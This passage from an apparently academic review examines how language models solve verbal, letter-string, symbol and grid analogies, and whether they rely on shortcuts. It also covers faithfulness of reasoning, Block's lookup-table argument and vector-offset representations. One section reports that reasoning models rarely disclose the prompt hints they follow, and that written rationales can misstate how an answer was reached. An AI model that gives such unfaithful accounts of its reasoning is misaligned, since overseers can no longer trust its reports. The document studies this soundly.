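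### Word association

Young children often solve verbal analogies by association. Asked to complete "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to ?", a child may say "egg", which goes with chickens but ignores the relation between horse and stable. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025), Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues tested language models for the same shortcut. They gave eight models and 120 adults 855 Dutch analogies that 14,006 children aged seven to twelve had worked on through an online learning platform. Each analogy had five answer options, all associated with the third word, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

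To measure how many analogies the models could solve by association alone, Johnson and colleagues left out the first pair and asked only "chicken is to ?". They then removed every analogy that a model had solved this way and recalculated its accuracy on the rest. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Full analogy | Third word only | Full analogy, after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
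| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association. The scores from the third word alone are weak evidence for this, because adults who saw only that word got 57% right, about as many as the best models. In many of these analogies, one option evidently suits the third word best, so a solver can pick it without seeing the first pair. The lower scores in the last column are also hard to interpret, because the analogies removed were probably the easiest, and any solver's score would have fallen without them.

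The last column is better evidence that the strongest models have another method. It covers only the analogies that a model got wrong when it saw just the third word. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini answered 73% to 80% of these correctly once they also saw the first pair. On Gemini's set of these analogies, seven-year-olds scored 10%, half of what guessing would give, and twelve-year-olds scored 40%. The seven-year-olds' below-chance score suggests that something drew them towards wrong options, as association would.

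Wrong options that were closely associated with the third word made the analogies harder for the children and for every model except Claude. After the removal, this effect was no longer detectable for GPT-4o or Gemini, but they made so few errors that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The models' wrong choices had little in common with the children's. GPT-4o's and Gemini's wrong choices were somewhat closer to the adults', but only four adults answered each analogy. Johnson and colleagues say that behavioural tests like theirs cannot determine which mechanism the models use.

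### Copying the changed letter

In Stevenson and colleagues' letter-string study, unfamiliar alphabets lowered the models' scores but not the children's. The models' wrong answers give some idea of how they reached them. In the problem a b → a c, g h → ?, the expected answer is g i. A solver that copies the new letter, c, from the first pair would answer g c. This strategy, which Stevenson and colleagues call the literal rule, requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order.

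The literal rule fits the source but ties the relation to one particular letter. It accounted for 21% of Gemma 2's answers, 13% of GPT-4o's, 8% of Llama 3.1's and 5% of Claude 3.5's. These answers made up more than a third of GPT-4o's errors. Neither the adults nor the children gave literal answers, though people gave some in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment.

Claude 3.5 made a different kind of mistake, applying only one of two required changes in 19% of its answers. For instance, if d e becomes d f f, then g h should become g i i, but a solver might answer g i, which omits the repetition, or g h h, which doesn't advance the second letter. Children made this mistake in 6% of their answers and adults in 2%. Stevenson and colleagues note that it is common when a problem exceeds a child's processing capacity. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 had nearly the same overall accuracy, 58% and 60%, but Claude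 made this mistake about twice as often.

### Patterns in the symbols

Musker and colleagues wrote problems that pair words with strings of symbols, and the solver has to supply the last string. The solver can use the words, reasoning that a square is to a rectangle as a circle is to an oval, or ignore them and continue the pattern in the symbols. The researchers then changed the problems so that one of these approaches became harder or impossible.

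| Condition | Rows shown | Last row | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | square → C C C, rectangle → c c c, circle → C C | oval → ? | c c |
| Rows reordered | rectangle → c c c, circle → C C, square → C C C | oval → ? | c c |
| Symbols only | C C C, c c c, C C | ? | c c |
| Unrelated words | banana → C C C, fireplace → c c c, bean → C C | plug → ? | c c |
| 2-by-n | pants → H # H, glove → X # X, torso → V, foot → Z, head → M, shirt → V # V | hat → ? | M # M |

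The main sample was 194 students at Brown University. 132 of them worked on these problems and 62 on a second set. Each student solved four problems from one condition and saw the correct answer after each one. The models' prompts likewise included the earlier problems and answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B were the strongest of the seven models.

In the default condition, none of the three models differed significantly from the students. But each model's odds of giving the expected answer were only about half the students', and with 18 students a real gap of that size could easily go undetected, so the result doesn't prove equal ability.

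Reordering the rows did not affect the students' scores, but it lowered all three models' scores. With the rows reordered, the models' odds of success were between a tenth and a fifth of the students'. In the default order, a solver can apply the change between the first and second rows again to the third. Reordering breaks this shortcut without changing the words or the set of symbols. The models' default scores therefore depended partly on the order of the rows.

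With symbols only, the students and GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, Claude 3 about 80% and Llama-405B about 50%, so the problems can be solved without words. Adding unrelated words leaves the symbol pattern intact, so a solver that ignored words would do just as well. With unrelated words, the students' rate of expected answers was about 15 percentage points lower than in the default condition. Claude 3's was about 50 points lower, and GPT-4's was 40 to 60 points lower, depending on the order of the rows.

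Musker and colleagues infer that the students noticed the words were useless and ignored them, while the models could not. The result is also evidence that the models had not been solving the default problems from the symbols alone, because then "banana" and "fireplace" would not have lowered their scores. The human result is uncertain, however, because only 14 students saw unrelated words, and on one of the quizzes everyone got a perfect score. When only the last word was out of place, with "lime" instead of "oval", the students did badly too.

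The 2-by-n condition is the most direct test of the symbols-only shortcut. The words show that a shirt covers a torso and a hat covers a head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would see that V and V # V form a pair and that four other strings lack a partner. The missing string could then be H, X, Z # Z or M # M, so a guess would be right one time in four. The students and Claude 3 were right about 70% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama-405B were right about 35% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from the shortcut.

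Claude 3 must have used the words to do so well. GPT-4's low score is harder to explain. It is consistent with the shortcut, but unrelated words also hurt GPT-4's performance badly, and they would not affect a solver that used only the symbols. Perhaps the words influenced GPT-4's answers even though it could not pick out, from six rows, the one that goes with "hat". A longer problem may also have been harder for other reasons. Checking whether GPT-4's wrong answers were mostly H, X and Z # Z would be a better test, but Musker and colleagues classify errors only for the experiment as a whole. Overall, GPT-4's errors resembled the students', but 64% of Claude 3's errors fell outside the categories that covered most of the students' mistakes, compared with 23% of the students' own errors.

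Controls of this kind can fail for trivial reasons. When the problems used only symbols, GPT-4's score ranged from about 20% to nearly 100% depending on small changes to the prompt. The lowest-scoring prompts didn't indicate that the problem was unfinished, so GPT-4 often started a new problem instead of completing the old one. A researcher who used only those prompts might have concluded that GPT-4 could not continue a simple pattern.

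### Properties of words

In the second study, the symbols depended on properties of the words, as in the problem where the number of symbols matches the number of legs an animal has. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the students in any of the four conditions. GPT-4 did about as well as the students when a single category, such as being a mammal, determined the symbol. It outscored them, 0.7 to 0.4, when two properties together determined the string. Its score fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 when the number of symbols had to match a quantity such as legs or wheels. Counting was probably the obstacle, because GPT-4 also gave the wrong number of asterisks when asked to complete simple sums written in asterisks.

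Musker and colleagues' example of a problem with two properties can be solved from the symbols alone, although they intended these problems not to be. "Grandfather" gets one exclamation mark and "grandmother" one asterisk, "father" gets two exclamation marks and "mother" two asterisks, and "brother" gets three exclamation marks. A solver could give "sister" three asterisks without knowing what any of the words mean. This was the condition in which GPT-4 beat the students, and a shortcut like this may have helped it.

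Musker and colleagues conclude that the best models may show how people could solve analogies, but probably not how they actually do, since even Claude 3 was sensitive to row order and unrelated words when the students were not. The sensitivity to row order also matters for whether the models use a systematic mechanism, because a process that matches rectangle with square by their meaning should work whichever row comes first. Musker and colleagues think it increasingly unlikely that the models succeed through "a myriad of heuristics", but they do not rule it out.

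### Rules that models state

A more direct way to look for shortcuts is to ask the solver for its rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with 480 test grids. The models tested included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour, and had to write down both the rule and the new grid. People had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study.

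The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three categories. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle is about, an unintended rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's unintended rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This happened to fit the demonstrations and gave the right answer.

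The table shows which rules came with correct grids, when the models could also run Python code.

| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

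o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure rises to 9% when the rules that the researchers could not classify are left out.

The unintended rules also often failed on the next grid, as one would expect of shortcuts that fit the three demonstrations by accident. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. For Gemini, the figures are about 95% and 54%. Part of this gap may exist because hard puzzles cause both strange rules and wrong grids.

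Some unintended rules are too general to be called shortcuts. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase magenta cells next to any empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is close to a general definition of being outside a closed shape, although Beger and colleagues count the rule as a substitute for the concept of containment. It would work on many new grids, unlike a rule that sorts colours by their arbitrary code numbers.

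The code numbers also make the comparison with people uneven. The people saw colours and could not have sorted them by number, and nobody has tested whether they would use such rules if they saw the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this, but argue that high scores on number grids have led others to credit models with humanlike abstraction, and that the rules undermine that inference.

When the models received images instead of numbers, accuracy understated rather than overstated how often they found the intended rule. With code, o3 produced correct grids for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so a wrong grid did not always mean that they had missed the rule.

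### Testing one rule on many grids

Another way to catch accidental rules is to test each one repeatedly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

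One explanation is that the model often found a rule that worked for some grids and not others. Another is that it had the right rule but occasionally slipped when writing out the grid. A solver that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten grids right in only 35% of the puzzles. Slips could therefore explain much of the inconsistency, but such a solver would get 90% of the grids right, while the model got 63%.

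Mondorf and colleagues tested the first explanation on a much smaller model that they trained on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of cases with three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58% with 24. One would expect this improvement if the small model had been learning partial rules, because more demonstrations rule out more accidental patterns. But additional training examples can also help in other ways, and the result may not carry over to a large model that is given the demonstrations in its prompt.

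### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

In the ConceptARC tests, a model may not have used the rule it wrote down. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, even when both were wrong, and found a match in 92% to 98% of the number puzzles. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers. But a model could have reached the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The models gave the rules in their final answers, separate from the reasoning they had done beforehand.

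The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The overall proportion of rules in each category hardly changed. The results are therefore a good estimate of how often these models state unintended rules, but a single rule is poor evidence of how a model generally solves that puzzle.

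Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a question about routes. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer by way of the written text. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer directly, and the text may be a plausible story alongside it. The paper separates three properties:

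- The text is sufficient if knowing it makes the answer more predictable.
- It is complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer.
- It is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

The match between rules and grids is evidence only of sufficiency. Completeness is harder to achieve. In a common test of completeness, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models disclosed their use of such hints less than 20% of the time. Analogy problems can also contain unintended hints. GPT-4 did better on story analogies when the correct story came first, and a model influenced by the order could still explain its answer entirely in terms of causes and effects.

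Whether a model needs its written reasoning seems to depend on the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to succeed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. For analogies, this suggests giving more weight to written steps when a model fails without them. GPT-4 did better on shuffled alphabets when it could write out its reasoning, so the text probably helped it reach its answers. On a b c d → a b c e, which models can answer immediately, the same kind of text could have no effect on the answer.

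Claude 3's written reasoning can clearly differ from the process behind its direct answers. In one of Musker and colleagues' problems, square is E K C, rectangle is E % K % C and circle is C K E, so oval should be C % K % E. Claude 3 did well on such problems when it answered directly, but its scores fell sharply when it had to reason step by step. On this problem, it wrote that the first letter was the first letter of the shape's name, which is false for both square and rectangle, and answered O K L. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved the same problem in writing by identifying the inserted percent signs.

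Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning and measures whether the text that follows changes accordingly. In a letter-string problem, one could replace "successor" with "predecessor" in the written rule. If the answer changed to match, the written rule would be a cause of the answer. The experiment would not show how the model found the rule, because that happens in the activations before the words appear.

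## What robustness can and cannot establish

Experiments with altered problems depend on an inference from a solver's accuracy on the new versions to the way it solves analogies in general. Lewis and Mitchell state this inference outright and apply it to people as well as models. It has two premises:

- A solver with a systematic mechanism will do about as well on variant problems as on the originals.
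- A solver that relies on shortcuts, or on similarity to its training data, will do much worse on the variants.

A sharp drop in accuracy on variants of an analogy problem rules out a systematic mechanism only if a systematic solver would have stayed accurate. Such a solver can still do badly when the variants are harder for reasons unrelated to the analogy. Similarly, steady accuracy rules out heuristics only if a heuristic solver would have failed, and it can do well on variants that its heuristics happen to cover.

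### Systematic solvers that fail

People's results count against the premise that a systematic solver stays accurate across variants of a problem. Lewis and Mitchell's participants also lost accuracy on some variants, such as the reworded stories and the symbol problems that involved a change of form. Webb and colleagues add that people's ability to reason by analogy in a subject varies greatly with their expertise in it. If every drop in accuracy showed that a solver lacked a systematic mechanism, people would lack one too. Someone could accept that conclusion, but then a drop would not show a difference in kind between people and models.

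Psychologists who study children and animals often face failures that are hard to interpret. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends that AI researchers borrow their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, where it explains why fluent speakers get lost in long sentences with nested clauses. They know the grammar but run out of working memory.

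Infants are another example. When psychologists show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect objects to fall. They drop their toys as if they didn't know this, but apparently only because they have poor control of their hands.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looked for similar effects in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using the digit matrices from Webb and colleagues' original study. In one condition, the model had to write the missing digits. In the other, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed list of options and counted the most probable one as its choice.

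Both conditions draw on the same probabilities, but they can give different results. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the right answer, 9, and 0.3 to a digit that is not on the list. It would be more likely to write that digit than 9, but it would choose correctly from the list if every wrong option had a probability below 0.2.

The gap between choosing and writing tended to be wider in smaller models in every family except Pythia, where it hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training, and its accuracy improved earlier at choosing than at writing. A researcher who tested only writing would therefore have underestimated smaller models and earlier stages of training more than larger models and later stages.

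Guessing may explain part of this result. A model that knew nothing would sometimes choose the right option by luck but would hardly ever write it, so the weakest models could show a wide gap without any hidden ability. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and Frank found the same pattern in a word prediction test that did not involve choosing. Models gave the last word of a passage a lower probability when a prompt asked which word came next than when they simply continued the text, and the drop was larger in smaller models.

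### Keeping the systematic hypothesis testable

Every analogy problem requires something besides analogy, at least reading the symbols and producing an answer in the right format. A defender of the systematic hypothesis can therefore blame any failure on one of these other demands. GPT-4 may have failed on shuffled alphabets because it could not count, on problems with a moved blank because it had to answer out of sequence, and on reordered stories because it lost track of the first one. Each explanation could be right, but if every failure gets its own explanation after the fact, no result can count against the hypothesis.

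The definition of an auxiliary demand does not prevent this. Hu and Frank describe a demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability a test should measure, and they acknowledge that this definition is informal. They try to distinguish demands from difficulty using an arithmetic test, where larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand. For analogies, the distinction depends on what counts as part of the ability, and the two sides of the counting dispute disagree about that.

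Appeals to auxiliary demands are more trustworthy when researchers measure the demand separately and predict in advance which problems it will affect. For example, if counting is the obstacle, a model that names letters equally well in two alphabets should solve analogies about equally well in both. Claude 3.5 did not fit this prediction in Stevenson and colleagues' study, which shows that the explanation can fail a test.

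Measuring a demand separately can also show how much of a model's failure it could explain. In Lewis and Mitchell's check, GPT-4 named neighbouring letters correctly at least 97% of the time. Even if a problem needed four such lookups and the errors were independent, GPT-4 would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). That is about twice its actual score on the simplest problems, so a defender of the systematic-mechanism view would have to identify and measure another demand.

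Researchers can also test people under a constraint that they suspect affects a model's answers. Some image-recognition networks, which have to pick from a fixed set of labels, label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels seem absurd to people. Firestone describes an experiment in which people had to choose from the same kinds of labels and agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. A similar experiment with ConceptARC would give people the grids as numbers instead of colours.

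Comparisons between models and people also go wrong when researchers assume, without testing, that people would do well. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. Lewis and Mitchell avoided this bias by testing people on the same variants as the models.

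Sometimes a failure persists after researchers address the plausible constraints on performance. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as good evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

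Firestone reaches a similar conclusion about one group of image-recognition networks, which had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so the obvious constraints could not explain the failure. Another test might still reveal the ability, but few superficial explanations are left. The result applies to those networks and not to language models, but it shows that researchers can take auxiliary demands seriously without excusing every failure.

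### Heuristic solvers that succeed

A solver that relies on heuristics can still pass a robustness test if it has enough of them to cover the variants. Any finite test has a finite list of correct answers, so in principle a solver could pass it without using the relation behind the analogy at all.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known version of this argument. It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and types its next line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

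Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, matters for judging that it lacks intelligence. The debate about analogy requires only the weaker point that very different processes can produce the same answers. A table listing every analogy problem with its answer would match a perfect systematic solver on every test.

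Such a table would have to be enormous. Block estimates that an hour-long conversation might contain 100 sentences, each with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument targets a definition of intelligence. Claims about language models, however, concern real machines with limited storage.

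Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that passing a Turing test is still very strong statistical evidence against memorization. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Speech carries about β = 16.7 bits of information per second, so there are roughly 2^(βt) possible conversations lasting t seconds. A machine that needs at least one bit for each conversation, and can store N bits, will run out after

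t = log₂(N) / β seconds.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. A machine with a store one mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber calculates that even at a wildly unrealistic density of one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, the machine would last only about 27 seconds, because signals would take too long to cross a larger store.

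The same reasoning applies to letter-string problems. The 26 letters can be arranged in 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, different orders. A table with the answer to a single problem in every order would need about 400 trillion entries for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model. A model that does well on new, randomly shuffled alphabets is therefore not looking up stored answers.

Storage limits do not rule out heuristics in the same way, because one rule can cover any number of problems. For example, a solver could copy the letter that follows the target's last letter in the printed list, which works for almost every target in all 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets. Similar rules could delete a repeated letter or replace the first letter with the one before it. The solver could then use simple cues to choose a rule, such as extending the target if the source string gets longer. Half a dozen such rules might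 solve most of the simplest letter-string problems in any alphabet.

Block anticipates this possibility too, suggesting that a more practical machine might combine a small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords, so it could respond to a sentence without having a stored reply to it. If someone mentioned their father, for example, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him.

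Success on a broad test makes a collection of heuristics less plausible, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a test uses 6 relations, 20 kinds of material and 10 formats. A solver with a separate rule for every combination would need 1,200 rules, while a systematic solver would need to handle only the 36 individual items and combine them. If a model did well on nearly all the combinations after seeing few of them in training, that would favour a systematic mechanism, but not decisively, because a large model has many thousands of neurons and could easily contain 1,200 narrow rules.

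The heuristic hypothesis can also become untestable, because its defenders can explain any success by proposing another heuristic. Defenders of a systematic mechanism can likewise explain any failure by proposing another auxiliary demand. Researchers can keep the heuristic hypothesis testable by naming the heuristic and its expected errors in advance, as they do in tests for particular shortcuts.

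### How much a single result should count

An example with invented numbers shows how auxiliary demands affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model is systematic or heuristic, so each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50. The researcher then gives the model a problem with a shuffled alphabet. A systematic solver would fail half the time because the problem requires counting, and a heuristic solver would fail 90% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is systematic:

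(0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.36

The failure is evidence against a systematic mechanism, but not very strong. Suppose the researcher removes the need to count, so that a systematic solver fails only 5% of the time and a heuristic one still fails 90% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability of a systematic mechanism to about 0.05.

Removing the demand could also help the heuristic solver. For example, code might help it by turning letters into familiar number patterns. The last row of the table assumes that removing the demand reduces the heuristic solver's failure rate to 30%.

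| Illustrative test | Systematic solver fails | Heuristic solver fails | Probability of systematic after a failure | Probability of systematic after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting required | 50% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Counting removed | 5% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Counting removed, heuristics helped | 5% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.58 |

If the change helps both kinds of solver, a success is much weaker evidence of a systematic mechanism, raising its probability only from 0.50 to 0.58. The best variant would be one that a systematic solver nearly always gets right and a heuristic solver nearly always gets wrong. Making a problem harder for both does not produce such a variant.

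Repeating a flawed test may not help either. Five independent failures on problems that require counting would lower the probability to about 0.05, as much as one failure on the better test. But a model that cannot count will probably fail all five for that reason, so the failures would not be independent and together may be little stronger evidence than the first alone. Thousands of letter-string problems can therefore measure a model's accuracy precisely while providing little evidence about its mechanism.

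### What behaviour can settle

Webb and colleagues say that a full account of analogy in language models will require studying internal mechanisms as well as behaviour. Behavioural tests can still show that a model did not rely only on a particular shortcut, if that shortcut predicts a definite score, as it did in Musker and colleagues' 2-by-n condition.

Tests can also find where a mechanism stops working, even if nobody knows what the mechanism is. GPT-4, for example, handled addition and subtraction far better in the original I-RAVEN puzzles than in the enlarged ones. If researchers found what looked like a general procedure for addition inside the model, they would need to explain why it did not work on the larger puzzles. The procedure itself might break down, or the model might not supply it with the right numbers, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two.

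Wrong answers are often more informative than accuracy about how a solver works. Two unrelated solvers that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of problems by chance, so similar scores do not imply similar methods. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, some people's wrong answers followed unexpected but valid rules, and these rules were sometimes quite inventive. When the source changed a wrong letter to the correct one, some people worked out how far that letter had moved along the alphabet and moved a letter in the target by the same amount. GPT-4's unexpected rules were all literal, such as always replacing the last letter with e.

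GPT-3 and GPT-4 also made mistakes that people very rarely made, such as adding two letters instead of one, reversing the target or repeating it. A theory of how these models solve analogies should explain these errors as well as the correct answers. For example, if a model reverses the target even though its activations represent the successor relation, the theory has to explain why that representation did not determine the answer.

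## Relational information in model activations

The simplest way a language model could represent the relation in an analogy is as a fixed difference between activation vectors. Researchers first found such differences in word embeddings, which are older and much simpler than language models. An embedding gives each word a single vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it in text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors.

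### Vector offsets

The best-known example is king − man + woman ≈ queen. For any analogy A : B :: C : ?, the method subtracts the vector for A from the vector for B to get an offset, adds the offset to C, and picks the word w whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the result:

D = the word w with the highest cos(w, B − A + C), where cos(v, w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

When the method works perfectly, the vectors for the four words form a parallelogram. Psychologists proposed this model of human analogy in 1973. If the same offset worked for every pair of words with a given relation, it would represent that relation separately from the words.

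*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that high scores on this test can be misleading. When any word could be the answer, the formula returned C in 93% of cases. Researchers therefore usually exclude A, B and C, but the closest remaining word to C is often the right answer. Linzen tested a solver that ignored A and B and returned C's nearest neighbour. It got 70% of plurals right, since "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the first pair is. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%. The nearest-neighbour solver worked less well for most other relations. Across all 14 kinds, it averaged about 24%, compared with 60% for the full formula.

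Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain this by splitting up the score that the formula gives to the right answer. Apart from a scaling factor, it is the sum of three terms:

C · D + (B − A) · (D − C) + (B − A) · C

The first term measures how similar C and D are. The second measures whether the two offsets agree, which is what the test is supposed to detect. The third does not depend on D. In the embedding examined, the first term was by far the largest.

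Similar offsets are not enough evidence of a shared relation either. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing will resemble the offset from China to Paris, even though both pairs are mismatched. Fournier and colleagues therefore tested whether the offsets of true pairs resemble one another more than those of shuffled pairs. They did in several popular embeddings, so these embeddings do contain this regularity, although the usual test measures it poorly.

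Some relations cannot be represented by adding a fixed vector. Suppose adding v turned every word into its opposite. Then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0, and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. Relations in which several items share an answer have a similar problem. If Chicago + v = Illinois and Springfield + v = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield must also have the same vector. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the parallelogram model with people's judgments of relational similarity. They found that the model captured some relations better than others, and they attributed its deeper limitations to the geometry of vector spaces.

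### Similar arithmetic inside transformers

A transformer's activations contain information besides word meanings, such as spelling, grammar and position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that this extra information hides the offsets between related words. They used the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings to filter the activations of Llama-2-7b. Arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China then gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% on the unfiltered activations. This test was easier than the usual one because the answer only had to be the nearest of the words in that task's dataset, although the words given in the problem also counted as possible answers, which made it harder.

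In that experiment, the researchers did the arithmetic themselves. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for a case in which the model does the arithmetic itself. They asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and, after each layer, converted the activation at the answer position into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. The top prediction was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The MLP in layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the activation.

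Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and tested it on text unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The model would normally continue the pattern with "China", but when they replaced the output of six upper MLP layers with the saved vector, the top prediction became "Beijing". The vector came from a single question about Poland, so it acted as a "get the capital" offset that did not depend on the country.

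The effect was often weak. Across all countries, the vector raised the correct capital city from about tenth place to third on average, but put it first only 21.3% of the time. Similar vectors put the right word first for 53.5% of words to be capitalized and 7.8% of verbs to be changed to the past tense. In GPT-J, a larger model, the method worked well only for capitalization. The question about Poland also named the relation, so the model did not have to infer it from a pair of words, as it would in an analogy.

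Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, and only when the model had to recall the answer from training. When the answer was already in the prompt, removing many of the MLP layers harmed performance comparatively little. A letter-string problem with a printed alphabet contains its answer in the prompt, so the model probably needs another mechanism to solve it.

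Offsets may also predict which answers are good even if models don't use them to find answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 846 word analogies and had people rate the answers. On average, raters scored answers from five of the models slightly higher than human answers, mainly because the human answers included a long tail of poor ones. Answers that came closer to forming a parallelogram in a standard word embedding got higher ratings, with a standardized effect of 0.193. The effect was smaller, between 0.033 and 0.094, when Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms in the activations of four of the models.

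Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models need not represent analogies as parallelograms internally. The evidence is indirect, because they tested whether the models' geometry predicts human ratings, not whether the models use that geometry. They also used unfiltered activations, and in Feucht and colleagues' experiment, leaving activations unfiltered hid much of the structure.

### Function vectors

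Researchers often study relations by giving a model several example pairs, as in hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?. This is an analogy problem with more than one source pair. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that carry the relation from the examples to the position where the model answers. They extracted what they call a function vector in four steps:

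1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, giving prompts such as hot → small, big → dirty, so that the examples no longer showed a relation.
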